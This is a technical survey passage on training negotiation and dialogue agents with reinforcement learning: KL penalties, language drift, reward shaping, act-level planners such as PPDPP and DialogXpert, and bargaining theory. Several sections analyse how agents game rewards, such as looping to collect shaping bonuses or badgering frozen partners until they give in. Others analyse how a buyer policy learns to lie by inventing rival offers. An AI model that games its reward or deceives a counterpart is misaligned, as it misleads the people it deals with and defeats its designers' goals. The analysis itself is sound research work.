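Korbak and colleagues also point out that without a penalty the best policy always produces the message with the highest reward, even if the reward is perfect. They call this distribution collapse, and argue that this kind of training succeeds more because of the penalty than because of the pursuit of reward. Their evidence is that reward alone tends to produce degenerate text, while a method that fits a target distribution without reinforcement learning gets results comparable to training with the penalty. The argument is stronger for open-ended text than for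 negotiation, where always making the best offer is not necessarily a fault. They concede that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings such as $\beta$.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for whole sequences of steps, but in a conversation the seller writes part of the sequence. The buyer's low opening earns 0.9 one time in five, and the high opening earns 0.3 nine times in ten. With equal priors and $\beta = 0.1$, applying the formula to whole dialogues gives the low opening a probability of 99 per cent, because dialogues that end at 32 have by far the largest weight. In that distribution, however, the seller accepts nearly every low opening, which no buyer can bring about. The best achievable policy uses each opening's average reward in the exponent, 0.18 for the low opening and 0.27 for the high one, and opens low 29 per cent of the time.

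### Warm starts and the fight against language drift

A warm start is supervised training on example dialogues before reinforcement learning begins. Its main benefit is that the policy sometimes succeeds from the outset. If a warm start raises the success rate from 2 to 20 per cent, the share of four-dialogue GRPO groups in which every dialogue fails drops from 92 to 41 per cent. However, a warm start sets only the policy's starting point, and later updates can undo its effect. Dialogue researchers therefore looked for ways to keep using prior knowledge throughout training.

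Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, used a pre-trained dialogue model both as the initial weights and as the reference for a KL penalty. Their chatbot learned from a fixed set of conversations between people and more than 40 earlier models. The rewards came from signs of a good conversation, such as positive sentiment and longer chats. The chatbot used Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each possible word and favours the highest estimate. Because the vocabulary had 20,000 words and the chatbot could not try anything new, some estimates were bound to be too high, and Q-learning would favour those words. The penalty counters this by lowering the reward for words to which the pre-trained model gives low probability. It also rewards variety, because $-\log \pi$ is larger for words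 that the policy rarely uses.

*Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tracked how far policies moved from the pre-trained model during such training. Without the penalty, the policies moved away quickly and never stopped. One comparison system built its messages word by word, sampling candidate words from the pre-trained model and choosing the one with the highest estimated reward. Its messages were still nearly random, because the network estimating the rewards had itself drifted.

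Fluency is also an incomplete safeguard, because a buyer and seller who learn together could come to use "a fair price" to mean 34 while still writing ordinary English. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) studied this kind of drift in a translation game. Agents that had started with natural language drifted under a task reward. They communicated best when training rewarded likelihood under a language model and also tied their words to pictures, which kept the meanings stable.

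Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, compared three ways of combining a prior with a reward. A speaker described one of two pictures so that a listener could pick it out, and the speaker's knowledge of English came from human captions. In the first method, they trained the speaker on captions and then on the reward, with a KL penalty. In the second, they trained it on both together, weighting the captions at 0.1 or 1. In the third, they froze the caption model, used it to generate 20 candidate descriptions, and trained only the choice among them.

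Choosing among captions from a frozen model worked best with human listeners. The reward doesn't change the weights that produce the English, so the speaker can't forget the language. A test with human speakers suggests why choosing is enough for this task. On difficult pairs, listeners were right 81 per cent of the time when the speaker sent a random human caption and 97 per cent when the speaker picked one that set the pictures apart. However, the right message must be among the candidates, and a message with a probability of 1 per cent appears in a set of 20 only 18 per cent of the time.

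Another way to stabilise the policy is to keep training it on human examples. Lewis and colleagues did this by alternating supervised and reinforcement updates. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) describes a method that instead adds a supervised loss to the self-play loss at every step.

### Supervision in turns or at the same time

In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared these two arrangements in small language models that answer requests by calling software tools over several turns. Each attempt earned a reward of 1 if both the calls and the final state were correct, and 0 otherwise. When trained with GRPO alone, the 1.5-billion-parameter model first mixed fragments of tool calls into ordinary replies, and later produced little except an opening tool-call marker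 followed by an end-of-turn marker.

The researchers tried several kinds of supervision:

- A warm start on correct solutions, followed by GRPO.
- Inserted solutions: a correct solution replaces one of the eight attempts in each group.
- Hints: two of the eight attempts get a hint, which the training program removes before computing the update.
- Corrections in turns: reinforcement learning pauses for supervised training on questions where every attempt failed.
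- Reflections in turns: as above, with added written analyses of the model's attempts by GPT-5-mini, a stronger model.

The first two columns of figures show each model's average test score on the benchmark used for training. The last two show the smaller model's scores on a second benchmark with unfamiliar tools, in the usual call format and in a new one.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B | New tools, usual format | New tools, new format |
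|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 12.50 | 31.6 | 26.00 |
| Supervised only | 16.75 | 20.00 | 24.1 | 0.00 |
| GRPO only | 0.00 | 1.50 | 0.0 | 24.75 |
| Warm start, then GRPO | 17.25 | 0.00 | 6.5 | 0.00 |
| Inserted solutions | 1.50 | 0.00 | 23.2 | 25.75 |
| Hints | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.0 | 22.50 |
| Corrections in turns | 20.00 | 23.25 | 21.6 | 8.75 |
| Reflections in turns | 25.75 | 19.50 | 25.8 | 12.00 |

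Alternating supervision clearly beat simultaneous supervision on the original benchmark. The group advantages help explain why. When seven attempts fail and the inserted solution succeeds, that solution gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. The update then pushes the policy hard towards text it would almost never have written. Hints cause another mismatch, because the model writes with the hint in its context while the training program computes probabilities without it. This is much like the error that *RTPO* found with shortened histories.

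The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, though. The simultaneous methods used a single learning rate for everything, and Hao and colleagues suggest it may have been too low for the supervised part. The reflections also brought in knowledge from a stronger model. And the KL coefficient was only 0.0001, so we can't tell from the collapse under GRPO how a substantial penalty would have performed.

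A warm start helped the smaller model, but nearly all of the gain came from the supervised training, and GRPO added half a point. The larger model improved at first and then collapsed. The researchers attribute the collapse to a small mismatch in format, because the prompts during reinforcement learning contained an empty reasoning block that the supervised examples in the warm start lacked.

Supervised training hurt performance with unfamiliar tools. On these tools, every trained version scored below the untrained model in both the usual format and a new one, and the model with supervised training alone fell to 0 in the new format. The model trained with GRPO alone scored 0 in the usual format but 24.75 in the new one, close to its untrained level. It had kept most of its ability to use tools but could no longer express it in the format it trained on.

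### Paying for progress

Designers can also shorten the wait for a reward by paying for progress during the conversation. The danger is that the policy comes to prefer the payments to the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this, called potential-based shaping. The designers give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and add to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the bonus

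$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

Suppose the buyer's potential is $(50 - \text{seller's asking price})/20$, and is 0 before the seller names a price and after the conversation ends. The seller asks for 48, comes down to 44, and sells at that price. Without discounting, the bonuses are 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3. The buyer gets early credit for the concession, but the last bonus cancels the first two, so its total reward is still 0.3.

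From any state $s$ onward, the bonuses add up to $-\Phi(s)$, because each potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If $Q(s,a)$ is the expected future reward of action $a$, shaping changes it to

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

The subtracted amount is the same for every action available in that state, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change and the best policy stays the same. This also holds with discounting, because the factors of $\gamma$ cancel in the same way.

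The same sum shows which algorithms can benefit from the bonuses. If the algorithm credits every action with the dialogue's total reward, as simple forms of REINFORCE and GRPO do, the bonuses add only a constant, which GRPO subtracts along with the group average. If it credits each action only with later rewards, the potential acts as a state-dependent baseline, which can reduce noise. Klassen (2016) notes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 paper, that the ideal potential is the state's value under the best policy. With that potential, every state's new value under the best policy is zero, so a critic has very little to learn.

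Most hand-made bonuses lack the subtraction. Suppose the designers give the buyer a reward of 0.2 whenever the seller's price drops from 48 to 44, and no penalty when it goes back up. A buyer that can make the seller move back and forth between the two prices gets more reward by prolonging the conversation than by buying. Klassen cites an early experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) in which a simulated cyclist was rewarded for riding towards its goal but not penalised for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around the starting point. Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same risk for a football robot, which could get so much reward for touching the ball that scoring no longer matters.

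Leaving out only the last step is enough to cause a problem, because a buyer that brings the seller down to 44 and walks away would keep a bonus of 0.3, as much as the original reward for buying at that price.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, unless the designers know more about the task, any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or rescaling can make a worse policy look best in some task. But the guarantee for shaping covers only the best policy under the computed reward, so if inventing a rival offer is the best move before shaping, it is still the best move afterwards.

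### When the example dialogues are poor

Warm starts, KL penalties and supervised updates all draw on example dialogues, so they share the faults of those examples. Suppose the people in the data rarely held firm, and the buyer's prior probabilities are 0.94 for a reasoned counter-offer, 0.01 for a firm low offer and 0.05 for a lie. At $\beta = 0.5$, the firm offer then has a probability of under 2 per cent, down from 34 per cent. Weakening the penalty to reduce the prior's influence makes the problem worse. At $\beta = 0.1$, the buyer lies 98 per cent of the time and makes the firm offer less than 0.5 per cent of the time.

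*Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents* (Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2021) tested how poor examples affect agents that learn to play the item-division game from *Deal or No Deal?*. The agents exchanged abstract moves such as proposing, insisting and agreeing. From the human data, the researchers selected dialogues in which fewer than half the moves were distinct. These dialogues tended to be short and contained a lot of agreement. They trained agents on these dialogues with 20 random seeds, then tested the agents against a stronger model trained on the full dataset.

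Supervised training alone produced a passive agent that agreed readily and ended up with fewer points than its partner. Reinforcement learning against a frozen copy of that agent instead produced one that repeated unfair proposals until its partner gave in. This second agent had the highest lead in points but the lowest rate of agreement. Its partner had the same poor training, so it seldom penalised the repeated proposals. A frozen partner can therefore pass on the bias in its training examples even when the learner no longer imitates them.

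Alternating supervised and reinforcement updates prevented the badgering but brought back the passivity. In one printed negotiation with a person, the agent trained this way agreed to give up everything, including a ball worth 6 points to the agent and nothing to the person. The agent scored 0 and the person scored 10.

A bonus did not solve the problem either. Kwon and colleagues added a point for any Pareto-optimal agreement, meaning one that neither side could improve on without making the other worse off. The agents agreed more often, but a smaller share of their agreements were Pareto-optimal. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the all-or-nothing bonus came too rarely for the agents to learn from it.

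Their own method improves the partner during training. The partner flags negotiations containing the moves to which it assigns the lowest probability, an expert shows how to respond, and the partner retrains on those responses. The learner continues with ordinary reinforcement learning. In simulation and with 101 people, this agent won more points relative to its partner than the agent trained with alternating updates. In both settings, it also reached more agreements, and more Pareto-optimal ones, than the agent trained by reinforcement learning alone. People still outscored every agent on average, including the expert, which suggests that the negotiations in even the full dataset were milder than real bargaining.

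The expert was the model trained on the full dataset, so this method had access to better examples than the other methods did. When the initial dialogues were more varied, querying the expert on randomly chosen negotiations worked better than selecting surprising ones, so this selection mattered less than the paper's title suggests.

In a further test, the learner started with a random policy and no example dialogues. Ordinary reinforcement learning barely changed the policy. When the expert corrected only the learner's partner, the learner began to make profitable proposals and negotiated for an average of 12 turns instead of 5.9, although it never trained on the expert's moves.

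## Choosing the move separately from the wording

NJFun's policy chose from a short list of dialogue acts, and templates put the chosen act into words. Later systems kept the choice of act separate from its wording but replaced the templates with retrieved sentences or a neural network. Reinforcement learning then changes only the choice of act, and any act missing from the list has a prior probability of zero.

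### Ten choices or five hundred

Suppose the agent speaks ten times in a dialogue. If it picks one of 15 moves each time, it makes ten choices, and there are $15^{10}$, or about 577 billion, possible sequences of moves. If it instead writes 50 tokens each time, it makes 500 choices. With a vocabulary of 13,928 words, as in CraigslistBargain, there are about $10^{2072}$ possible sequences of tokens.

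A trained language model gives nearly all of those sequences a negligible probability, so the number of choices matters more than the number of sequences. If each choice adds equally to the noise in an update, the noise from 500 choices has about seven times the standard deviation of the noise from ten choices, and reducing it to the same level takes 50 times as many dialogues. The real difference is smaller because a fluent model gives many words a probability close to one, and those words add little noise.

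With fewer alternatives, the same choice also comes up more often. The buyer in the running example needed 136 dialogues to tell two openings apart, or 68 for each. At that rate, comparing 15 openings would take about 1,000 dialogues, whereas a particular 50-word message may never occur twice.

Finally, the component that writes the sentences stays fixed, like the frozen caption model of Lazaridou and colleagues, so its wording can't drift. But the agent can still learn to choose bad moves, which the component then expresses in good English.

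### Dialogue acts and retrieved sentences

He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, collected the CraigslistBargain dialogues and built a negotiator with three parts:

- The parser uses keyword rules to turn each message into a coarse dialogue act. "I could do 44 if you collect it today" becomes counter(44).
- The manager, a small neural network, reads the acts so far and picks the next one, such as counter(38). It has fewer than ten types of act, and it rounds prices to steps on a fixed scale.
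- The generator looks up sentences that people used for the same type of act in a similar context, and fills in the new price.

The act leaves out the seller's request for collection today, so the manager doesn't receive it. The generator receives the full conversation, so it can still find a suitable sentence.

The researchers used policy gradient to train the manager and an end-to-end network, which writes its messages word by word. Each trained for 5,000 dialogues against a frozen supervised partner. The reward was the agent's own utility, the fairness of the deal or the length of the dialogue, and failing to agree always earned −1. People then bargained with each system and rated from 1 to 5 how reasonably human its behaviour was. On CraigslistBargain, human partners scored 4.3 and reached deals 91 per cent of the time.

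| Training | Rating, words | Rating, acts | Deals, words | Deals, acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 3.0 | 3.3 | 75% | 84% |
| RL for own utility | 1.7 | 2.8 | 31% | 22% |
| RL for fairness | 1.8 | 3.0 | 75% | 68% |
| RL for length | 1.9 | 3.0 | 85% | 40% |

Later work describes word-level reinforcement learning as degenerate. For example, Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019) wrote in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* that applying it directly leads to incomprehensible utterances. The results from He and colleagues support a narrower claim, because their networks' output was severely repetitive but mostly comprehensible. On CraigslistBargain, each network's three most frequent sentences made up 81.6 per cent of the output for the utility-trained network and all of it for the other two. The utility-trained network opened almost every conversation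 with "i can pick it up" and then named its target price.

The word-level network trained for fairness in the item-division game was an exception. People gave it a rating of 3.2, close to the 3.5 for its act-level counterpart, because most of its offers were reasonable and people accepted them at once. Unlike Lewis and colleagues, He and colleagues did not use supervised updates to limit language drift. Their experiment therefore shows what can happen without such protection, but it did not test how a word-level network would perform with it.

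Restricting the agent to choosing acts protected its language but did not give it a good strategy. The act-level agent trained for its own utility learned to repeat its offer and refuse to move, because the frozen partner gave in after a few turns. People became annoyed and left. In the few deals it closed, it got its target price, for a utility of 1. But if each failure counts as −1, as it did in training, its average reward with people was about −0.56, compared with −0.11 for the supervised manager. The agent trained for fairness also made less fair deals with people than the supervised manager did. On both tasks, the highest-rated system used no reinforcement learning. It learned from human data to predict the type of act, and hand-written rules filled in the offer.

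### Moves that the network invents

Zhao and colleagues considered hand-written acts too limited for complex conversations, so they had a network learn its own from human dialogues. The network represents each reply as a code of ten symbols, each with 20 possible values. A second network, the decoder, turns the code into words. Reinforcement learning then changes which code the agent picks but does not change the decoder.

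In the item-division game, their word-level agent did receive the supervised updates of Lewis and colleagues. It reached an average reward of 7.61 with the simulated partner, slightly above the 7.27 for latent actions, as these codes are called. But its perplexity on human messages rose from 5.23 to 8.23, while the latent-action agent's rose only from 5.35 to 6.14. The word-level agent's distinct responses over the test scenarios fell from 109 to five, while the latent-action agent's rose from 58 to 202. The word-level agent had learned to keep asking for the hat and the ball, because the simulator would then give way. This is better evidence against word-level training than the 2018 experiment, because here the supervised updates did not prevent the repetition.

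On MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about trains, hotels and similar services, both kinds of agent succeeded about 79 per cent of the time. Perplexity rose to 17.11 for the word-level agent and to 5.22 for the latent-action agent.

The smaller number of decisions and the frozen decoder are the more likely causes of these results. A short list of moves can't be the cause, because ten symbols with 20 values each allow about ten trillion codes. Even with a frozen decoder, training often diverged when the codes were continuous numbers instead of symbols. The researchers suspect that the policy began choosing codes that the decoder hadn't been trained on. They tested all of these agents with simulators or recorded dialogues, so it is unknown whether people would have found the 202 responses more persuasive.

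### A small planner for a frozen language model

Designers who use a large language model to write the messages do not need to retrieve sentences or build their own decoder. *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains only a planner, PPDPP, based on the much smaller language model RoBERTa. The planner reads the conversation and picks one of 11 moves in bargaining, eight in emotional support or five in tutoring. (An earlier labelling of CraigslistBargain has 15 acts, but four of them only end the negotiation.) The program translates the move into an instruction, such as to propose a new price, and adds it to the prompt of a frozen ChatGPT, which writes the message.

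ChatGPT also plays the other speaker and the judge. After each exchange, the judge answers a multiple-choice question about progress ten times, and the program converts the answers to numbers and averages them. The dialogue ends when the average reaches a threshold or after eight turns, and each turn that doesn't end the dialogue carries a penalty of 0.1. In bargaining, success is the buyer's share, which is 0 at the seller's target price and 1 at the buyer's. The planner learns by plain policy gradient over about 1,000 dialogues.

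The bargaining test used 188 items and counted the buyer's share as 0 when there was no deal. ChatGPT without a planner reached a deal on 38.3 per cent of items, and its average share was 0.159. With a planner trained only to imitate human choices of move, it reached a deal on 66.5 per cent and averaged 0.228. Reinforcement learning lowered the deal rate to 61.2 per cent but raised the average share to 0.338. The average share in completed deals therefore rose from 0.34 to 0.55, so the planner had learned to bargain harder.

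In emotional support, the imitating planner succeeded slightly less often than no planner (73.1 per cent against 76.9), but reinforcement learning raised its success rate to 84.6 per cent. A list of moves is therefore of little use if the planner picks badly from it. Leaving out the warm start made little difference in any task. One likely reason is that ChatGPT writes a sensible message whatever the move, so even an untrained planner succeeds often enough to learn.

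PPDPP's bargaining policy can choose to make a counter-offer, but ChatGPT sets the price, so the policy has no direct control over the number that determines the buyer's reward. In He and colleagues' negotiator, the price was part of the act. When Deng and colleagues replaced ChatGPT with Vicuna or LLaMA 2, two openly available models, to write the buyer's lines, the buyer won larger shares but closed fewer deals. They suggest that ChatGPT compromises more readily. The next section covers formulas that set the price.

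### DialogXpert: propose, rank and track emotion

Rakib, Mehrish and colleagues (2025), in *DialogXpert*, let a frozen language model narrow the list before a trained network chooses. The final version, which Rakib and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, works as follows at each turn:

1. An emotion tracker, which is a prompt to the frozen model, names the other speaker's current emotion in a word. The program adds the word to a running history, such as "hopeful, annoyed".
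2. The frozen model reads the conversation, the emotion history and the list of moves, and proposes the four best.
3. A small value network scores each of the four. It consists of three trainable layers on top of BERT, a frozen text encoder.
4. The frozen model writes one sentence that carries out the chosen move.
5. The same model replies as the other speaker, and then acts as the critic that supplies the reward. In emotional support the reward is −1 if the patient feels worse, −0.5 for no change, 0.5 for some improvement and 1 if the problem is solved. In bargaining it is the buyer's share, or 0 without a deal.

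The value network uses Q-learning. For a move $a$ in state $s$ that earns reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, it moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

with $\gamma = 0.999$. Suppose the buyer makes a counter-offer and the seller keeps talking, so $r$ is 0. If the network values the best next move at 0.6, the target is about 0.6, and an estimate of 0.4 would rise. Value spreads backwards one turn at a time, so the network can learn from a single turn without giving every move in the dialogue the same credit. Four candidates also leave fewer overestimated values to favour than the 20,000 words of Jaques and colleagues' chatbot did.

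The table shows results for bargaining, plus the success rate in emotional support. The share again counts failed negotiations as 0.

| System | Deals | Buyer's share | Turns | Support success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPDPP | 61.2% | 0.338 | 5.62 | 84.6% |
| DialogXpert, Vicuna 13B | 94.2% | 0.381 | 2.93 | 96.5% |
| Same, without RL | 75.6% | 0.347 | 5.13 | 87.5% |
| DialogXpert, Qwen 1.8B | 92.7% | 0.379 | 2.78 | 98.1% |
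| DialogXpert, Qwen2.5 14B | 97.5% | 0.439 | 2.32 | 98.8% |
| Same, without RL | 87.5% | 0.295 | 3.64 | 94.0% |
| Same, without proposer | 91.7% | 0.360 | 3.31 | 92.4% |
| Same, without emotion | 91.4% | 0.316 | 2.75 | 96.1% |

With Vicuna, DialogXpert succeeded more than 94 per cent of the time in bargaining, emotional support and tutoring, taking fewer than three turns on average. It makes about four language model calls per turn, whereas DPDP, a planner that simulates possible continuations, makes about 30.

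### One model in every role

The comparison with PPDPP mixes results from different test conditions. Rakib and colleagues label PPDPP's results as Vicuna's, but the figures are identical to those Deng and colleagues obtained with ChatGPT in every role. The two buyers therefore faced different sellers and judges.

The same problem affects comparisons between versions of DialogXpert. Replacing Vicuna with Qwen changes the buyer's voice, the seller and the critic as well as the proposer. Rakib and colleagues argue that because one model is used throughout, any gain must come from the planner. That is true when the versions being compared use the same model, such as with and without reinforcement learning, but not when they use different models.

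With Qwen2.5 14B, DialogXpert had a deal rate 36 percentage points higher than PPDPP's. Without reinforcement learning it was still about 26 points ahead, so adding it contributed only ten. Both systems chose from 11 moves, so the list of moves can't explain the 26-point lead. That lead must come from some mixture of a better proposer, a buyer with better wording, a more agreeable seller and a more lenient critic. With the same list and no reinforcement learning, switching from Vicuna to Qwen2.5 14B added 12 points.

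Reinforcement learning made a larger difference to the price. It raised the Qwen buyer's average share from 0.295, which was below PPDPP's, to 0.439. But DialogXpert leads PPDPP on this measure because it closes more deals. In completed deals, its buyer won a smaller share, about 0.45 compared with 0.55 for PPDPP's.

The clearest evidence about the proposer comes from the version without it, which had to rank the whole list. Its deal rate was 5.8 points lower, and its success rate in emotional support was 6.3 points lower. (The paper's text gives different figures for this test, but they match the version without reinforcement learning.) In a separate test in the 2025 preprint, the buyer's share varied with the number of candidates, from 0.397 with two to 0.433 with four and 0.378 with five.

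The value network's contribution is less clear than the table suggests. The preprint's captions describe an agent that picks its moves at random half the time, while its appendix describes randomness that falls from 100 to 10 per cent during training. If the captions also apply to the tests, half of the moves behind the reported results were chosen without using the learned values.

An emotional support dialogue succeeds when the critic judges that the patient's problem is solved, which happened after fewer than three turns on average. Rakib and colleagues acknowledge that the critic sometimes ends these conversations too early. Such errors raise the success rate and shorten the dialogues. To justify the critic, they cite a test in the PPDPP paper in which Vicuna scored above 90 per cent as a judge and simulated user. That test provides no evidence about Qwen 1.8B, which recorded more successes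 in emotional support than the much larger Vicuna, possibly because a small model simulates a patient who is easier to help or judges success more leniently.

Human annotators saw a smaller difference. Four of them compared DialogXpert with PPDPP on 20 emotional-support dialogues, with Vicuna as the model for both. They preferred DialogXpert overall in 51 per cent of judgements and PPDPP in 41 per cent, a gap that could easily be due to chance. On 20 tutoring dialogues, the figures were 40 and 38 per cent.

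### What the emotion tracker added

Removing the emotion history lowered the Qwen2.5 14B version's deal rate by six points and cut the buyer's share by more than a quarter. The effect on emotional support was smaller, at 2.7 points, although that task is about emotions. The seller's instructions call for persuasive sentences and don't mention feelings, so the tracker may be summarising the negotiation's progress more than detecting emotion.

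How the emotions affect the choice of move is also unclear. The final paper states in one place that the value network takes the emotion history as input, and in another that it doesn't and benefits only through the proposer. The second account fits the bargaining results poorly, because it implies that removing the proposer also removes the emotions' influence on the choice. Yet the version without the proposer won a larger share (0.360) than the version without only the emotions (0.316). The critic's prompt also contains the emotion history. If the researchers removed it there too, the test changed both the agent and the critic judging it.

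### Moves outside the list

DialogXpert's 11 bargaining moves include greeting, asking, informing, proposing, agreeing and disagreeing, but there is no move for walking away or for offering something besides money. People in CraigslistBargain often made non-money offers, such as picking up the item in return for a lower price. The frozen model may write such an offer while carrying out a counter-offer, but no update can make the policy choose it more often. The proposer narrows the choice further, because the value network can't select a useful move outside the final four.

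The list also does little to prevent unwanted behaviour. If the frozen model carries out "inform" by inventing a rival offer, and the lie leads to a cheaper deal, the reward reinforces "inform". The policy has no separate action for telling the truth, so it can't learn to inform the seller honestly.

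## Priors from negotiation theory

A planner that picks "make a counter-offer" must still choose a price, and DialogXpert's list of moves gives the buyer no way to walk away. Negotiation theory covers how much to offer at each point and which deals to refuse. Designers have used it in formulas that set the price, in the utility an agent maximises, in rewards for recognised strategies, and in the rules of the training game.

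### Limits, alternatives and a fair price

A negotiator's reservation price depends on its best alternative to a deal. The buyer in the running example has a limit of 50 because it has that much to spend and no other shop to buy from. If another shop sells the same item for 45, the buyer's reservation price drops to 45. The zone of possible agreement, the range between the two reservation prices, then narrows from 30–50 to 30–45. If the other shop charges 28, there is no zone, and the buyer should leave.

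Theorists need a principle for choosing among the prices in the zone. John Nash (1950) proposed the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses this product as a standard of fairness. For the buyer and seller it is

$$(50 - p)(p - 30),$$

which has a slope of $80 - 2p$ and peaks at a price of 40. The product is 100 there, 96 at 38 and 84 at 44. If the buyer could pay 45 elsewhere, the solution would move to 37.50, so a good alternative improves the price even when the buyer never uses it.

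Neither side can calculate this price during the negotiation, because each hides its own limit and has a reason to misstate it. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that, under broad conditions, no set of bargaining rules can then secure every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Some negotiations therefore fail because of hidden information, and even perfect training would not prevent those failures.

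### How fast to concede

Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998) described negotiators whose offers depend on how much time has passed. Chang gives a common form of the rule. For a buyer who starts at 25 and must reach 50 by round ten, the offer in round $t$ is

$$p(t) = 25 + 25\left(\frac{t}{10}\right)^{1/c},$$

where $c$ is the concession factor. A firm buyer has a factor below 1 and saves its concessions for the end. A yielding buyer has a factor above 1 and makes them early.

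| Round | Firm ($c = 0.5$, exponent 2) | Steady ($c = 1$) | Yielding ($c = 2$, exponent 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.00 | 30.00 | 36.18 |
| 5 | 31.25 | 37.50 | 42.68 |
| 8 | 41.00 | 45.00 | 47.36 |
| 10 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 |

Suppose the seller follows a curve of the same kind, from 55 down to 30. The offers cross at 40 whether both sides are firm or both are yielding, but firm offers cross between rounds seven and eight, and yielding ones before round four. A yielding buyer who meets a firm seller pays about 45. Firmness therefore protects the price but delays agreement, and a seller who loses patience after round five will leave before two firm curves cross.

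These curves are also predictable. A seller who recognises the buyer's curve can wait until round ten and collect 50. Chang trained one network to make offers and another to accept or refuse them, and found that the networks learned to exploit opponents that follow such curves. A concession curve is so a risky choice for a frozen training partner, because the learner may discover little more than how long to wait.

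Other rules respond to the counterpart's behaviour. Under a tit-for-tat rule, a buyer matches the seller's last concession in proportion. If the seller comes down from 48 to 44, the buyer raises its offer by the same ratio, from 34 to about 37. The seller gains nothing by waiting, because this buyer moves only when the seller does. Chang's agents learned to cooperate with behaviour-based opponents, sometimes by making threats that would have hurt the agents themselves if carried out.

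### A formula for the price

*Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs* (Xia, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a deterministic offer generator to calculate the price and a language model to put the offer into words. Because a formula sets the price, the buyer can't exceed its budget by accident. In one test described below, an untrained model acting as the buyer offered more than its budget in about 10 per cent of negotiations.

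Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object that such a system hands the central decision to an external component, so the language model's own strategy never improves. A rule that depends only on time also ignores useful information. If a seller with a cost of 30 accidentally reveals in round one that it would accept 33, a yielding buyer will still offer 42.68 in round five unless someone has written an exception.

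### Fair and selfish utilities

Theory can also enter through the agent's utility, which says what the agent should want and leaves the tactics to training. The buyer's reward so far has been selfish, but many people don't judge deals that way. Fehr and Schmidt (1999) modelled a person who gains $x$ while the other side gains $y$ as having the utility

$$U = x - \alpha\max(y - x, 0) - \beta\max(x - y, 0),$$

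where $\alpha$ measures the dislike of getting less than the other side and $\beta$ the dislike of getting more. At a price of 34, the seller gains 4 and the buyer 16. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the seller guesses the buyer's gain correctly, its utility is 4 − 6 = −2, and it refuses. It accepts only at 35 or above, so its effective reservation price is higher than its cost. A buyer trained with a simulated seller that accepts anything above 30 would never learn this.

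*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared selfish and fair agents by having them divide books, hats and balls with people. In completed deals, the selfish agents averaged 6.79 points and the fair ones 6.28, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). The difference was no longer significant when the averages included conversations in which someone walked away and the agent got nothing. Lewis and colleagues' results had the same pattern. Leaving out failed negotiations favours a demanding agent, because its demands may have caused some of the failures.

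Chawla and colleagues trained one selfish agent with a partner that was also selfish, and it did better than the other selfish agents. Fewer of its negotiations ended in a walkaway, its human partners scored higher, and the two sides' combined score was the highest. This is likely because a selfish partner rejects one-sided demands, so the agent gains only by finding trades that suit both sides. The partner's utility served as the prior, and the agent's own utility did not need to include fairness.

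### Rewards for recognised strategies

Researchers divide bargaining strategies into distributive ones, which claim a larger share of a fixed amount, and integrative ones, which enlarge the amount. Zhan and colleagues list earlier systems built around each kind. For example, if a buyer and seller negotiate only the price, they have a total of 20 to share, whatever price they agree on. If they also discuss delivery, the seller might deliver the item at a cost of 1 to itself and a benefit of 5 to the buyer, which would raise the total to 24.

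At the AAAI conference in 2025, Priya, Chigrupaatii and colleagues presented *GENTEEL-NEGOTIATOR*, which rewards replies for using strategies from the theory. It negotiates over holiday packages and electronic goods. The researchers drew up eight labels from the negotiation literature and a reading of 80 dialogues:

- Four problem-solving strategies: active listening, using credentials to win trust, logrolling (giving way on a minor issue in return for a major one) and expanding the pie.
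- Three patterns of concession: gradual, large at the start, and structured so that shrinking steps signal an approaching limit.
- No strategy.

ChatGPT labelled the dialogues with human help. The agent is built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and contains several "experts", which are small networks trained to predict negotiation strategies, polite phrasing or key terms. After a warm start, REINFORCE with a learned baseline trains a policy that chooses which expert to use at each step. Unlike a manager that picks a dialogue act, this policy does not choose the strategy or price directly.

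The reward is a weighted sum of seven scores, two for negotiation strategy, two for politeness, two for coherence and one for not repeating the last reply. None of them depends on the price or on whether the parties agree. For strategy, a classifier $G$ compares the context $C$ with the reply $r$:

$$R = G(C) - \gamma\,G(r), \qquad \gamma \ge 1.$$

The reply is meant to match the strategies in the context, but the printed formula rewards the opposite. With $\gamma = 1$ and a context score of 0.8, a reply that scores 0.8 gets a reward of 0, while one that scores 0.2 gets 0.6. If the code follows the formula, any improvement in strategy came from some other part of the system.

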